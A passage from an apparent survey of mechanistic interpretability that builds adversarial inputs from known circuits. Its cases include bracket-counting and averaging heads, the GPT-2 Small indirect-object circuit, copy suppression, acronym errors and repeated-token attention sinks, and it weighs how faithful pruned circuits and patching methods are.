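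The formula also applies to the difference between two logits, where the distortion is usually much smaller. If c leads b by 0.5, the same 2% rescaling adds only 0.01 to the lead. This may partly explain why Ahmad and colleagues, who measured the difference between "true" and "false" answers, attribute at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked to normalization. Another possible reason is that they replaced values with realistic alternatives, which don't necessarily shorten the vector. When Gong and colleagues kept the normalization scales fixed, their method identified the known backup heads more accurately.

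In the letter model, the final normalization is an unlikely cause of the error on "acaaaaaabe". It divides all the letters' logits by the same number, so it can't move b ahead of c unless the two are nearly tied and fixed bias terms, which it doesn't rescale, decide the order. Normalization before the second layer is a more plausible alternative explanation. If a strong duplicate mark lengthens the vector at each repeated a, normalization shrinks any evidence for c in that vector. To test this, the author can copy only the second-layer normalization scales from the control run. If c then overtakes b, rescaling was enough to cause the error.

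### How the choice of intervention changes the result

One test is to copy a value from the control run into the adversarial run and see whether the right answer returns. Another is to copy a value from the adversarial run into the control run and see whether the error appears. These tests can give different results because the effect of the attention weights depends on the values at the positions they select. In the example where later letters hold the evidence for c, switching to the control's attention weights adds about 0.1 to c when the values are adversarial, but subtracts about 0.4 when the values come from the control.

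Vaidyanathan and colleagues show that this kind of interaction affects published results. They ranked attention heads by each test and compared the rankings. In GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.996 on a grammar task whose paired prompts were nearly identical. On the name task, with a comparison prompt that had no repeated name, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 Small and 0.15 in GPT-2 Medium. The most important name mover, head 9.9, had an effect of 2.58 when they restored its output in the altered prompt's run, but only 0.29 when they disrupted it in the original prompt's run. These differences are a reason to run both tests and to keep the control as close as possible to the adversarial string.

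The replacement value also affects the strength of an ablation. Suppose a neuron has a value of 6 on a true statement and 4 on its false counterpart. Setting the 6 to zero changes it three times as much as replacing it with the 4. Ahmad and colleagues point out that ablating with zeros or averages can therefore be much stronger on some prompts than on others, even if the researcher didn't intend this.

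*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) lists six choices that define an ablation: the size of the units, whether to alter units or the connections between them, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to damage a good run or restore a bad one, and whether to alter the circuit or everything outside it. Seven earlier studies combined these choices in different ways, so their scores are hard to compare. For example, a circuit in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery* (2025) with 0.43% of the model's connections scored 0.95 for matching the full model's behaviour when the replacement values came from matched prompts, but did poorly with zeros or averages. The paper attributes the poor results to the unusual internal states that zeros and averages cause, but they also mean that the high score applies only to the matched prompts.

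The effect of removing chosen heads also needs to be compared with the effect of removing random ones. Li and colleagues chose eight heads in Pythia-410M using only symbol prompts, then removed them while the model judged which of two claims more reports supported. Accuracy fell by 8.2 percentage points, compared with 0.8 when they removed random heads from the same layers. They also required the heads to pass a replacement test, because removing heads can simply disrupt the model. For one ordering of the symbols, removing 12 heads chosen by the removal test alone eliminated 70% of the effect of changing the symbol counts, compared with 66% for heads chosen by both tests. But the heads chosen by removal alone reproduced the effect less well, scoring 0.65 against 0.76.

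The table lists the main possible results for "acaaaaaabe". The patching rows concern whether c's logit rises above b's, even if a's logit is the highest.

| Result | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| The model also answers b to "dcddddddbe" | Sharing a head is not needed for the error |
| c's boost does not fall as repeated a's replace d's | Competition from the a's is not the cause |
| Head 1.0 accounts for little of c's lost lead | Another head or path caused most of the error |
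| Head 1.0's control attention weights put c ahead | Crowded attention in head 1.0 caused the error |
| Only the control values put c ahead, and the a's were lowering c | Head 1.0's output was harmful |
| Only the control values put c ahead, and the a's added almost nothing to c | Evidence for c was lost before head 1.0; test head 0.2 |
| The control's second-layer normalization scales alone put c ahead | Rescaling was enough to cause the error |
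| Ablating head 1.0 does not bring back c | Overload remains possible |

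## Exploiting heads that average: bracket matching and running totals

Head 1.0 of the letter model is a target because it scores some letters higher than others. A head that scores everything equally has a different weakness. Each of the $n$ positions then gets a weight of $1/n$, and the head's contribution to answer $t$ is a plain average:

$$c(i,t)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathrm{OV}(x_j,t)$$

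Some small models use heads that average to count. But an average only records a proportion, so 3 open brackets among 10 tokens give the same output as 6 among 20. An attacker can add neutral tokens, which dilute the signal, or tokens that push the average up or down. Both methods can work even when the head has only one job.

### A running total stored as an average

McDougall's November puzzle, from the same series as the letter model, uses a transformer with a single attention head followed by an MLP layer. The model reads a list of integers and, at every position, classifies the total so far as positive, zero or negative. The head attends equally to all the numbers up to that point. Its OV circuit has essentially one dimension, so a number $s$ contributes $s$ times a fixed vector $u$. The head therefore outputs the mean times $u$, and its output is the same at the end of the lists 1,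 1, 2 and 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2.

The mean always has the same sign as the total, so in principle it is enough to answer the question. The difficulty is that a total of +1 over $n$ numbers gives a mean of only $1/n$, which the model has to distinguish from 0.

According to McDougall, the direction $u$ lines up well enough with the answers' logits to give more than 50% accuracy before the MLP layer contributes. Without that layer, the model usually answers "zero" when the mean is close to zero. Six MLP neurons correct this by switching on sharply. Four of them respond to a positive mean by raising "positive" and lowering "negative", and the other two do the reverse.

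Dan Wilhelm, who submitted the best solution, showed that 100% accuracy is possible even without the MLP layer, though with a higher loss. McDougall had not expected this. An invented example shows how it can happen. Let $m$ be the mean, and let the logits of "positive", "zero" and "negative" be $km$, $b$ and $-km$, with small positive $b$. A total of zero then gives the answer "zero", and a total of +1 gives "positive" as long as

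$$\frac{k}{n}>b,\quad\text{or}\quad n<\frac{k}{b}$$

If $k$ is 10 and $b$ is 0.2, the model is right for lists of up to 49 numbers. At 20 numbers, "positive" is the most probable class but has a probability of only 47%, so a model can have full accuracy but a poor loss.

An MLP layer can make the change from "zero" to "positive" much steeper, but with any fixed threshold $\theta$ on the mean, the model will still misclassify a positive total $T$ as zero once $T/n$ falls below $\theta$.

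The list 1, −1, 1, −1, and so on efficiently tests how small an average the model can distinguish from zero. The running total is 1 at every odd position and 0 at every even one, so the correct answer keeps alternating while the average at odd positions shrinks from 1 to 1/3, 1/5 and 1/7. The first odd position at which the model answers "zero" shows roughly where the threshold lies.

A good control repeats the first nine numbers five times. This gives 45 numbers with a total of 5 and the same mean as the original nine, 0.11. The alternating list has a mean of 0.02 at position 45. If the model is right on the repeated list and wrong on the alternating one, length alone can't explain the error.

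McDougall reports no failures of this kind, and Wilhelm's result suggests the signal is large enough at the lengths the puzzle uses. An attacker might need longer lists, which may be unlike anything in the training data.

### Checking brackets by proportion

Checking brackets is almost the same problem as keeping a running total, with +1 for each open bracket and −1 for each closed one. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduces a method for testing explanations of models, and one of its two examples is a small transformer that classifies strings of round brackets as balanced or unbalanced. The transformer has three layers, each with two attention heads and an MLP, and accepts up to 40 brackets. Attention runs in both directions, so each position can draw on the whole string. The model gives its answer at a marker before the first bracket.

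A string is balanced if it passes two tests. The count test requires equal numbers of open and closed brackets. The horizon test requires that no suffix (a stretch running to the end of the string) has more open than closed brackets, because the extra ones would never be closed. For example, "(()" fails the count test, while ")(" passes it but fails the horizon test.

The researchers concluded that the model performs both tests with proportions. The count test checks whether exactly half of all the brackets are open, and the horizon test checks that the open share is at most half in every suffix. The work is divided as follows:

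| Part of the model | Job |
|---|---|
| Head 0.0 | At each position, average over the brackets from there to the end |
| First two MLP layers | Turn those averages into pass or fail |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 | Carry the result of the count test to the marker |
| Head 2.1 | Collect the results of the horizon test at the marker |

Head 0.0 writes nearly opposite vectors for the two kinds of bracket, with a cosine similarity of −0.995. If we call them $v$ and $-v$, and $p$ is the proportion of open brackets, the head's output is

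$$pv-(1-p)v=(2p-1)v$$

Now suppose that a suffix of length $L$ has $k$ more open brackets than closed ones. Then

$$p=\frac12+\frac{k}{2L}\qquad\text{and the output is}\qquad\frac{k}{L}\,v$$

With one extra open bracket in a suffix of length $L$, the proportion is $0.5+1/(2L)$ and the signal is $1/L$, just as for the running total. The proportion is 1 at length 1, 0.67 at length 3, 0.56 at length 9 and 0.514 at length 37. At length 37, the MLP layers have to distinguish 0.514 from 0.5.

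### Bracket strings that should be hard

The formula predicts that the model will have the most trouble with unbalanced strings whose only fault is one extra open bracket in a very long suffix. The longest suffix of this kind has 39 brackets and follows a single closed bracket. But the model also checks whether the first bracket is open, so it would probably still classify that string correctly. The best alternative starts with "())", which leaves a suffix of 37 brackets.

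All the strings below have 40 brackets and are unbalanced:

| String | Test it fails | Open share where it fails | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "())", then 19 open, then 18 closed | Horizon | 19/37 = 0.514 | Hard |
| 18 open, then 18 closed, then "())(" | Horizon | 1/1 = 1 | Easy |
| 19 open, then 21 closed | Count | 19/40 = 0.475 | Hard |
| 10 open, then 30 closed | Count | 10/40 = 0.25 | Easy |

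The second string is a close control for the first. Both have 20 opening and 20 closing brackets, and each fails the horizon test at exactly one position, by one bracket. The only important difference is the number of brackets after the fault. If the model classifies the first string as balanced and the second as unbalanced, dilution is a good explanation.

Head 0.0 also doesn't completely ignore the brackets before the suffix, which makes the first string harder. With equal attention to all 40 positions, the three brackets of "())" would get 7.5%, and the average would be exactly 0.5. If they get half that much, the average falls from 0.514 to 0.507, which halves its distance from 0.5.

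Random testing will rarely produce such strings. Among all strings of 40 brackets, about one in 2,300 consists of "())(" followed by a balanced string. The model's accuracy of 99.99% on random strings is therefore weak evidence that it classifies these strings correctly.

In the researchers' measurements, head 2.0 gave evidence of imbalance on about half the strings that failed only the horizon test, though it is supposed to handle the count test. They also found some evidence that head 1.1 detects certain horizon failures and passes that information on. An attack on the horizon test therefore has to get past heads 2.0 and 1.1 as well as head 2.1.

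Redwood Research trained the model partly on adversarial sequences that had fooled other models, and noted that it struggled with them. Redwood left those sequences out of its analysis, so the results don't show whether dilution was the cause.

ARENA, the course that McDougall's puzzles accompany, has an exercise on a bracket classifier with the same architecture. The arena-in-12-weeks study guide to the course, *Understanding models trained on small tasks*, lists adversarial examples among the optional extras but contains none. It links to an interactive version of the model that accepts any bracket string, so a reader can try the four strings above.

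The guide also plots how much heads 2.0 and 2.1 directly contribute to the answer on 3,604 strings. Head 2.0 contributes most when the counts differ and head 2.1 when the horizon test fails, but their roles overlap. According to the guide, the evidence is stronger for the count test than for the horizon test. An error on the string with 19 open and 21 closed brackets would therefore be easier to interpret than an error on the first string.

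### Testing the account with causal scrubbing

In causal scrubbing, which Heimersheim and Hobbhahn also used on Casper's network, the tester starts with a reference string whose label is known. For each part of the network that matters according to the explanation being tested, the tester picks another string that agrees with the reference on whatever the part is supposed to compute, and replaces the part's output with its output on that string. For parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation, the tester uses values from a random string. The tester then measures how well the patched network predicts the reference string's label.

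If the reference string passes the horizon test, we can replace the output of head 2.1 with its output on any other string that passes, however different the two strings are. If the model's answer changes, head 2.1 must be computing something other than the horizon test, or something in addition to it.

The researchers tested each version of their account on 2,000 random strings. "Loss recovered" is 100% for the intact model and 0% for a model whose outputs have been shuffled among the strings.

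| Explanation | Loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.0003 | 100% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 do the count test, and head 2.1 does the horizon test | 0.52 | 88% |
| The same, but heads 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the first bracket is open | 0.30 | 93% |
| As above, with head 0.0 supplying the proportion for the count test | 0.53 | 88% |
| As the 93% version, with the horizon test done separately at each position | 0.97 | 77% |
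| The same, with the proportions adjusted for head 0.0's attention to brackets before the suffix | 0.68 | 84% |
| The versions with losses of 0.53 and 0.68 combined | 1.22 | 72% |
| Shuffled outputs | 4.30 | 0% |

The broad division of labor is well supported, but the details are less so. The 72% is also less impressive than it sounds. About 26% of the strings are balanced, so a classifier that ignored its input and always gave a 26% chance of balance would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half of 1.22. One of the researchers later pointed this out, but added that the result is still meaningful because the model's predictions are so confident that each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss.

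One comparison directly supports the dilution argument. The researchers replaced head 0.0's output with a value calculated from the proportion alone, plus a remainder taken from another string, and the loss barely changed (0.53 instead of 0.55). So the proportion seems to be the part of head 0.0's output that matters for the count test.

However, the comparison provides little evidence about the MLP layers' threshold. Under the account of the horizon test, each suffix is only a pass or a fail, so scrubbing may exchange a suffix with a proportion of 0.514 for one with a proportion of 1. If dilution matters, the two suffixes are not equivalent, and exchanging them could hide an error the model makes on the first. One could scrub again and allow exchanges only between suffixes that fail by similar amounts.

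The first two explanations in the table also show why hand-built strings are useful alongside this method. The first left out the check that the string starts with an open bracket, yet it still recovered 88% of the loss. The researchers note that the score alone would not have revealed this omission. Strings such as ")(()", which have equal counts but start with a closed bracket, distinguish the two explanations immediately.

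### A bracket counter in a language model

The clearest published failures of an averaging head come from *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025). The team trained language models on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. A neuron in such a model has few connections, which makes it easier to trace what it does.

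They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model chooses between two continuations. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of neurons and channels (single entries of the model's internal vectors) that could perform it with all the others held at their average values, a process they call pruning. At the same level of performance, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller in sparse models than in ordinary (dense) models.

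One task is to close a Python list with the right number of brackets. A flat list such as "[1, 2" needs one closing bracket, and a nested list such as "[[1, 2" needs two. After about a day of work on the pruned circuit, Gao and colleagues described three steps:

1. The embedding of an open bracket writes to three channels of the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors.
2. In layer 2, head 125 adds these up into a single value that is active at each open bracket. Its queries are nearly zero and its keys constant, so it averages this value over all the tokens so far. It writes the result, which serves as a measure of nesting depth, to channel 1249.
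3. In layer 4, head 80 turns this measure into a yes-or-no decision. It uses the depth as its query and has a strong attention sink, a learned constant in the softmax that takes up attention without writing anything. At low depth the sink gets nearly all the attention. At high depth the attention moves to real tokens, and the head raises the logit of the double bracket.

The simplified circuit has seven nodes and four connections. The researchers made it that small by removing some components by hand and rescaling others to compensate. For example, layer 3 also writes to channel 1249, apparently to amplify what layer 2 wrote. Replacing layer 3's contribution with a multiple of layer 2's output raised the loss on ordinary code by 0.0007 per token, while deleting it raised the loss by 0.004. This supports treating layer 3's contribution as a repeat of the same signal, though they warn that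 careless rescaling can hide other functions.

### Two attacks on the bracket counter

Both attacks follow from step 2. If $m$ of the $n$ tokens so far are open brackets, the depth signal is proportional to $m/n$. An attacker can raise $m$ by adding brackets unrelated to the list, or raise $n$ by adding tokens that aren't brackets.

In this illustration with invented numbers, head 80 gives real tokens a combined score of $200\,m/n$ and the sink a score of 7:

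| Input | Tokens | Open brackets | Attention on real tokens | Closing brackets predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 40 | 1 | 0.12 | One |
| Nested list | 40 | 2 | 0.95 | Two |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray open brackets | 50 | 3 | 0.99 | Two (wrong) |
| Nested list in a longer context | 80 | 2 | 0.12 | One (wrong) |

The last row has exactly the same proportion as the first, so no setting of the threshold could get both right. More generally, suppose that flat lists have one open bracket and nested lists have two. A threshold $\tau$ on the proportion works for every context length from $n_0$ to $n_1$ only if

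$$\frac{1}{n_0}<\tau<\frac{2}{n_1}$$

and this requires $n_1<2n_0$. Real nested lists are often easier than this, because each new row adds another open bracket and keeps the proportion up. On this account, one very long row should be harder for the model than many short ones.

Gao and colleagues tried both attacks. A code comment with unmatched open brackets made the model close a flat list with two brackets. Making a nested list very long led the model to close it with only one. This second attack worked on the full model as well as the pruned circuit. The signal in channel 1249 shrank in proportion to $1/n$, and they report that the errors tracked the signal's size exactly.

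The long-list attack also worked on dense models of similar ability, which the paper presents as evidence that the weakness is not specific to sparse training. It makes no such claim for the stray-bracket attack, and its text doesn't give a failure rate for either attack. The results therefore show that both errors occur, but not how long a list has to be or how often a given comment works.

These inputs count as hand-built adversarial examples because the researchers derived the direction of each error from the circuit. A few controls would strengthen the evidence, since long lists are rarer than short ones and a model might handle them badly for reasons unrelated to averaging. If dilution causes the errors, putting a long, bracket-free comment before a short nested list should cause the same error, even though the list is ordinary and its opening brackets are close to the end. Adding a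 few stray open brackets to that comment should then restore the right answer.

Matched brackets would test the second step further. Head 125, as described, responds to open brackets and subtracts nothing when they are closed. If this description is complete, a comment whose brackets are all closed should mislead the model almost as much as one with stray brackets, provided that the open brackets are separate tokens. If only stray brackets work, some part of the model must account for the closed ones.

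### The dispute over pruned circuits

A pruned circuit can do a task differently from the model it came from. In 2026, Drori replicated the sparse-training work with models trained on simple English stories and confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits. But several findings suggested that the circuits were not faithful, meaning they did not reflect how the full models worked.

The first test used a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95% of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. So the method can find a working circuit for something the model presumably never learned to do.

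Drori also found that pruning changed how one attention head behaved. In the full model, the head attended strongly from the last token to the person's name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to everything, because pruning had removed its queries and keys. The circuit still worked because the remaining values were large only at names. Other nodes also took on new roles, including one that responded to men's names in the full model but to women's names after pruning.

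This is a particular concern for bracket counting because pruning had turned a selective head into an averaging one. Someone who studied only the pruned circuit would have predicted dilution in a head that could avoid it by attending to the name. Head 125 might have had the same problem.

In the last test, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model using sentences with one man and one woman, where choosing the opposite of the second name's gender works equally well. On sentences with two people of the same gender, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81, but many of the pruned circuits gave it a probability near zero. Pruning often found only this opposite-gender shortcut, and which solution it found depended on the random seed.

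These results don't carry over directly to the bracket circuit. Drori set the removed nodes to zero, which gave smaller circuits, while Gao and colleagues held them at their average values. Drori acknowledges that using averages might have been more faithful, and concludes that the pruning method is flawed, but not that sparse training is a mistake. Gao and colleagues concede that their circuits don't fully meet the standard of causal scrubbing. But they found that removing a circuit's nodes from the full model badly damages its performance, so the nodes matter even if the description of them is incomplete.

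In the later paper *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) removed single weights from unpruned models and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when each weight mattered. A weight passed if its rule accounted for at least 75% of the weight's effect on new text. Averaged over ten new samples, about 15% of the nonzero weights passed in the OpenAI model and 10% in Drori's sparse model. In the dense models, 1.5% passed in Drori's and 0.4% in Pythia-70M.

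This is good evidence that sparse training makes some parts of a model easier to understand. It doesn't show whether head 125 or head 80 works as described, because Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested only weights in MLP layers.

### Whether a successful attack answers the objection

The long-list attack answers part of Drori's criticism. Drori's strongest objection is that a pruned circuit can make wrong predictions about the full model on new kinds of input. In this attack, the circuit correctly predicted a surprising error by the full model. The signal in channel 1249 also fell as $1/n$, as it would if the head averaged but not if it attended only to open brackets. Pruning does not seem to have caused head 125 to average, unlike the head in Drori's example.

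The attack is much weaker evidence for the rest of the circuit. Any mechanism that compares an average with a threshold would fail on long lists, whichever head did the comparing. The attack also works on dense models, which don't have the same heads and channels, so the error can't identify the particular components in the sparse model. One success doesn't show that the pruning method works on other tasks either, especially since Gao and colleagues hand-picked the three circuits they studied for their apparent simplicity.

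A further test is to run the pruned circuit and the full model on the same lists and compare the lengths at which they fail. If the circuit fails at 60 tokens and the full model at 120, the full model also tracks depth in some way that the explanation leaves out. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* makes this kind of comparison for other published circuits.

The other is to patch channel 1249 by running the full model on a long nested list and replacing the channel's diluted value with its value from a short nested list. If the model predicts the double bracket again, the weak depth signal caused the error. If it does not, the correlation between that channel and the errors was misleading, and the explanation is wrong even though its prediction came true.

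## Constructed inputs for pretrained language models

Gao and colleagues trained their sparse models to be easy to trace. Most language models were not trained for interpretability, and they have hundreds of attention heads or more. To use such a model as a classifier, researchers write prompts with a few plausible continuations and compare only the logits of those continuations. Much of this work uses GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and an MLP.

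### How GPT-2 Small chooses between two names

*Interpretability in the Wild* studied how the model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, and the wrong one is "John", the subject. Across 100,000 such sentences, the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56. The right name's average probability was only 49%, because the model also assigns probability to words that aren't names.

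The researchers traced this behaviour to a circuit of 26 heads, which works in three main steps:

1. At the second "John", duplicate-token heads attend to the first "John" and write down its position. Induction heads supply the same information by attending to the word after the first "John".
2. At the last word of the prompt, four inhibition heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) attend to the second "John". They collect the information stored there and add it to the queries of later heads.
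3. Three name movers (9.6, 9.9 and 10.0) attend to names and copy whichever name they attend to. The altered queries steer them away from "John", so most of their attention goes to "Mary".

In the letter model, head 1.0 lowers the logit of a repeated letter directly. The inhibition heads instead prevent other heads from raising the logit of a repeated name.

The inhibition heads tell the name movers both which name to avoid and where it stands. To separate these two signals, the researchers patched in the inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. Let $P$ be 1 if the position signal points to the first "John" and −1 if it points to "Mary". Let $T$ be 1 if the name signal is "John", 0 if it is an unrelated name, and −1 if it is "Mary". The right name's lead over the wrong one was then approximately

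$$2.31P+0.99T$$

Position therefore matters more than the name. Reversing both signals changed the lead from 3.55 to −3.16, and the model favoured "John". An input that makes the inhibition heads point to the correct name should have the same effect without patching.

### Repeating the correct name

The circuit identifies the wrong name by its repetition, so the researchers wrote sentences in which the right name is repeated too. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between "John and Mary went to the store" and "John gave a bottle of milk to". The correct answer is still "Mary", since John wouldn't normally give the milk to himself. In the control, the inserted sentence was about John, so "John" occurred three times and "Mary" once.

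| Sentences | Average lead of the right name | Average probability of the right name | Wrong name has the higher logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 49% | 0.7% |
| Added sentence about John (control) | 3.64 | 59% | 0.4% |
| Added sentence about Mary | 1.23 | 36% | 23.4% |

Repeating the right name raised the error rate by a factor of more than 30. The control rules out the extra sentence itself as the cause, because adding a sentence about John made the model slightly more accurate.

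However, the effect is smaller than the paper's summary of the circuit predicts. The paper summarizes the circuit as an algorithm that lists the names, removes every repeated one and outputs the name that remains. With both names repeated, none would remain, and the model should do no better than chance, but it still preferred the right name in 76.6% of the sentences.

The researchers noticed that the inhibition heads attended to both the second "Mary" and the second "John", as one would expect if the heads were overloaded. They did not test whether this caused the errors, and they say they don't fully understand what happens in these sentences.

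### One overloaded head among four

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) investigated why the model does so well. They wrote 200 prompts in which "Mary" occurs once, 200 in which it occurs twice and 200 in which it occurs three times. "John" occurs twice in every prompt. They then compared the full model with the published circuit, which they isolated by replacing everything outside it with averages.

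| Occurrences of the right name | Lead in the full model | Lead in the published circuit | Lead in the extended circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3.48 | 3.12 | – |
| Two | 2.12 | 2.72 | 1.62 |
| Three | 1.23 | 3.17 | 0.97 |

The lead in the full model shrinks with each repetition of "Mary", as expected if the two names compete. But the prompts also get longer, and this comparison lacks a control like the earlier one, in which the extra sentence was about John. If the circuit suppressed whichever name occurred most often, the model should answer "John" to prompts that contain "Mary" three times, but "Mary" still led on average.

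Nainani and colleagues say that the model is about 89% confident in "Mary" when both names occur twice. A lead of 2.12 implies the same probability, $1/(1+e^{-2.12})=0.89$, if those two names are the only options. The 89% therefore doesn't imply an 11% error rate and shouldn't be compared directly with the 23.4% above, which is a share of sentences.

The attention patterns explain much of the model's resilience. When both names are repeated, inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the second "John" and the second "Mary". Heads 7.3 and 7.9 still attend overwhelmingly to "John", and head 8.10 also attends more to "John", so these three heads compensate for head 8.6.

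A rough calculation shows this is about the right size. Suppose that the four heads contribute equally, that the one that splits its attention evenly between the names sends no net signal, and that the other three attend only to "John". The combined signal is then three-quarters of its full strength. With $P$ and $T$ both at 0.75, the earlier formula gives a lead of 2.5, not far above the measured 2.1. The formula was fitted to other sentences, so the agreement is only suggestive.

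The published circuit, run alone, does better than the full model on the prompts designed to defeat it. This is a side effect of isolating the circuit. In the original sentences, only "John" repeats, so the circuit includes paths into the duplicate-token heads only from the second "John". Replacing all other paths with averages removes the information that "Mary" is repeated. Someone who tested an adversarial prompt only on the isolated circuit would conclude that the attack fails, even though it works on the full model.

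Restoring ten connections from the second "Mary" reduced the circuit's lead to 1.62. With three Marys in the prompt, restoring twenty connections reduced it to 0.97. Neither case required new heads. The published account therefore had the right heads but too few connections between them, and only prompts outside the original format revealed this.

The model also does better when the correct name comes first in the prompt, and Nainani and colleagues trace this to head 2.2, which attends mostly to whichever name appeared first. A set of prompts that always uses the same name order would therefore overstate the failure if it starts with "John and Mary" and understate it if it starts with "Mary and John".

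### A head that suppresses words already in the text

The name circuit also contains two heads, 10.7 and 11.10, that lower the logit of the correct name. *Copy Suppression* shows that head 10.7 does something similar on ordinary text. If earlier layers predict a word that has already occurred, the head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the word's logit. After "All's fair in love and", for example, earlier layers predict "love", and lowering its logit helps make "war" the top prediction.

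Both parts of this description can be seen in the weights. For 84.7% of tokens in the vocabulary, the token's own logit is among the ten that the head lowers most when it attends to that token. For 95.7% of tokens, the key that best matches a query consisting of a prediction of the token is the token's own key.

To find out how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers deleted everything else it does. For the 5% of words in the context that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, they kept only the part of the head's output from each word that lowers that word's own logit. They used averages for the other words. The change in the model's output probabilities was 23.1% as large as when they removed the head's direct effect entirely, so they credit copy suppression with the other 76.9%, but it explains only 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss on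 each token.

Suppression helps when the model would otherwise wrongly repeat an earlier word, as in a sentence about easy-to-guess passwords at Adobe, where the model tends to predict "Adobe" but the next word is "passwords". It hurts when the text does repeat the word. On a large sample of web text, the head worsened predictions almost as often as it improved them, although its average effect was helpful. Most heads in the last three layers also have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens.

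It should therefore be possible to write texts in which the head lowers the right answer, but harder to make it change the model's choice. The head responds to words that the model already predicts strongly, and these often have a comfortable lead. In the original name sentences, both suppressing heads work against "Mary" and "Mary" still wins. The best target is a text that calls for a repeated word and has a close rival that hasn't occurred yet. If the repeated word has a logit of 5 before suppression and the rival has 4, a suppression of 2 would be enough. (These numbers are invented.)

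A matched control for such a text is difficult to write. The head suppresses the word because it appeared earlier, but the model also predicts the word because of that earlier occurrence, so removing it changes both the suppression and the prediction. Replacing it with a related form doesn't work either, because the head also suppresses related words. In the researchers' example, "prisons" earlier in a text leads the head to suppress "prison". It is simpler to leave the text unchanged and replace the head's output with its average. The test should include head 11.10, which partly takes over when head 10.7 is missing (an instance of self-repair).

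Copy suppression could also have contributed to the errors in the name sentences. A second "Mary" gives head 10.7 another token to attend to when the model is predicting "Mary", and more attention to that token would lower the "Mary" logit further. Comparing head 10.7's contribution on the adversarial sentences and their controls would show whether copy suppression contributed. If it did, the inhibition heads explain only part of the errors.

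### Tracing acronym errors to a single head

In *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Language Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo worked in the opposite direction, from errors to mechanism. They studied how GPT-2 Small completes three-letter acronyms. Given "The Chief Executive Officer (CE", for example, it should answer "O". They compared the logit of the correct letter with the highest logit among the other capital letters, which treats the model as a classifier with 26 possible answers.

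To locate the circuit, the researchers replaced each head's output with its output on a prompt that had a different third word. Heads 8.11, 9.9 and 10.10 mattered most. All three seem to attend to the third word and copy its first letter.

The researchers then used gradients to look for third words that cause errors, keeping the rest of the prompt fixed. Because words are discrete and gradient descent needs continuous values, the program keeps a continuous version of the third word's embedding. At each step it finds the nearest real noun, measures how changing that noun's embedding would affect the error, and moves the continuous version accordingly. The search produced 1,000 adversarial prompts. By the paper's measure, words starting with A were six times more likely to appear in these prompts than in the original data, and words starting with S were three times more likely.

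Head 10.10 pushed hardest against the right answer on the prompts with A and S, and it favoured Q in both cases. This suggests a hand-built test that the paper doesn't include. An author could choose new nouns starting with A or S, predict the answer Q, and use nouns starting with other letters as controls.

The evidence doesn't establish that head 10.10 causes the errors, because the researchers chose prompts that the model got wrong and then looked for the component that contributed most to the wrong answers. A better test would patch in the head's output from a prompt that the model answers correctly. The sixfold and threefold increases also don't measure the error rate for ordinary words starting with A or S, because the search selects words that fail.

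Two of the three acronym heads also appear in the name circuit, where head 9.9 is a name mover and head 10.10 is one of its backups. The overlap isn't surprising, because copying a name and copying an initial are similar tasks, but it means that a description of these heads based on either task alone is too narrow. It also suggests an untried kind of overload, in which a single prompt contains both a name and an initial for head 9.9 to copy.

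### Long repetitions that resemble the start of a text

When a user asks them to repeat one word many times, some language models begin correctly and then drift into unrelated text. *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the way the models recognize the first token of a text.

Many heads in these models put their spare attention on the first token, which is then called an attention sink. In the models the researchers examined, the first attention layer marks the first token, and one or two neurons in an early MLP layer respond to the mark by adding very large values to that token's vector. Those values cause later heads to attend to the token.

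The first layer distinguishes the first token through attention. The models encode position only in queries and keys, so the values that a first-layer head averages contain no information about position. In LLaMa-2, first-layer heads tend to attend to tokens that differ from the current one. Under causal attention, however, the first token can attend only to itself, so each head outputs that token's own value. Later layers use this output to identify a first token.

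A long repetition produces almost the same output. Suppose that $k$ ordinary tokens come before $n$ copies of a word, and that each ordinary token has a score $s$ higher than each copy. From the last copy, the ordinary tokens together receive a weight of

$$\frac{k\,e^{s}}{k\,e^{s}+n}$$

All the remaining attention goes to copies with identical values, and an average of identical values is the same whether there are two of them or two thousand. With invented values of 10 for $k$ and 4 for $s$, the weight on the ordinary tokens falls as follows:

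| Copies of the word | Weight on the tokens before them |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.98 |
| 100 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 0.05 |

As this weight approaches zero, the head's output approaches what it would be for the word standing alone at the start of a text. Yona and colleagues prove a general version of this result for the output of a whole transformer. The first layer therefore has two jobs that conflict on these inputs, since it should mark the first token and leave every other token unmarked. The number of repetitions needed varied between models:

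| Model | Repetitions needed to create a false sink |
|---|---|
| LLaMa-1 7B | 450 |
| Mistral 7B | 1,200 |
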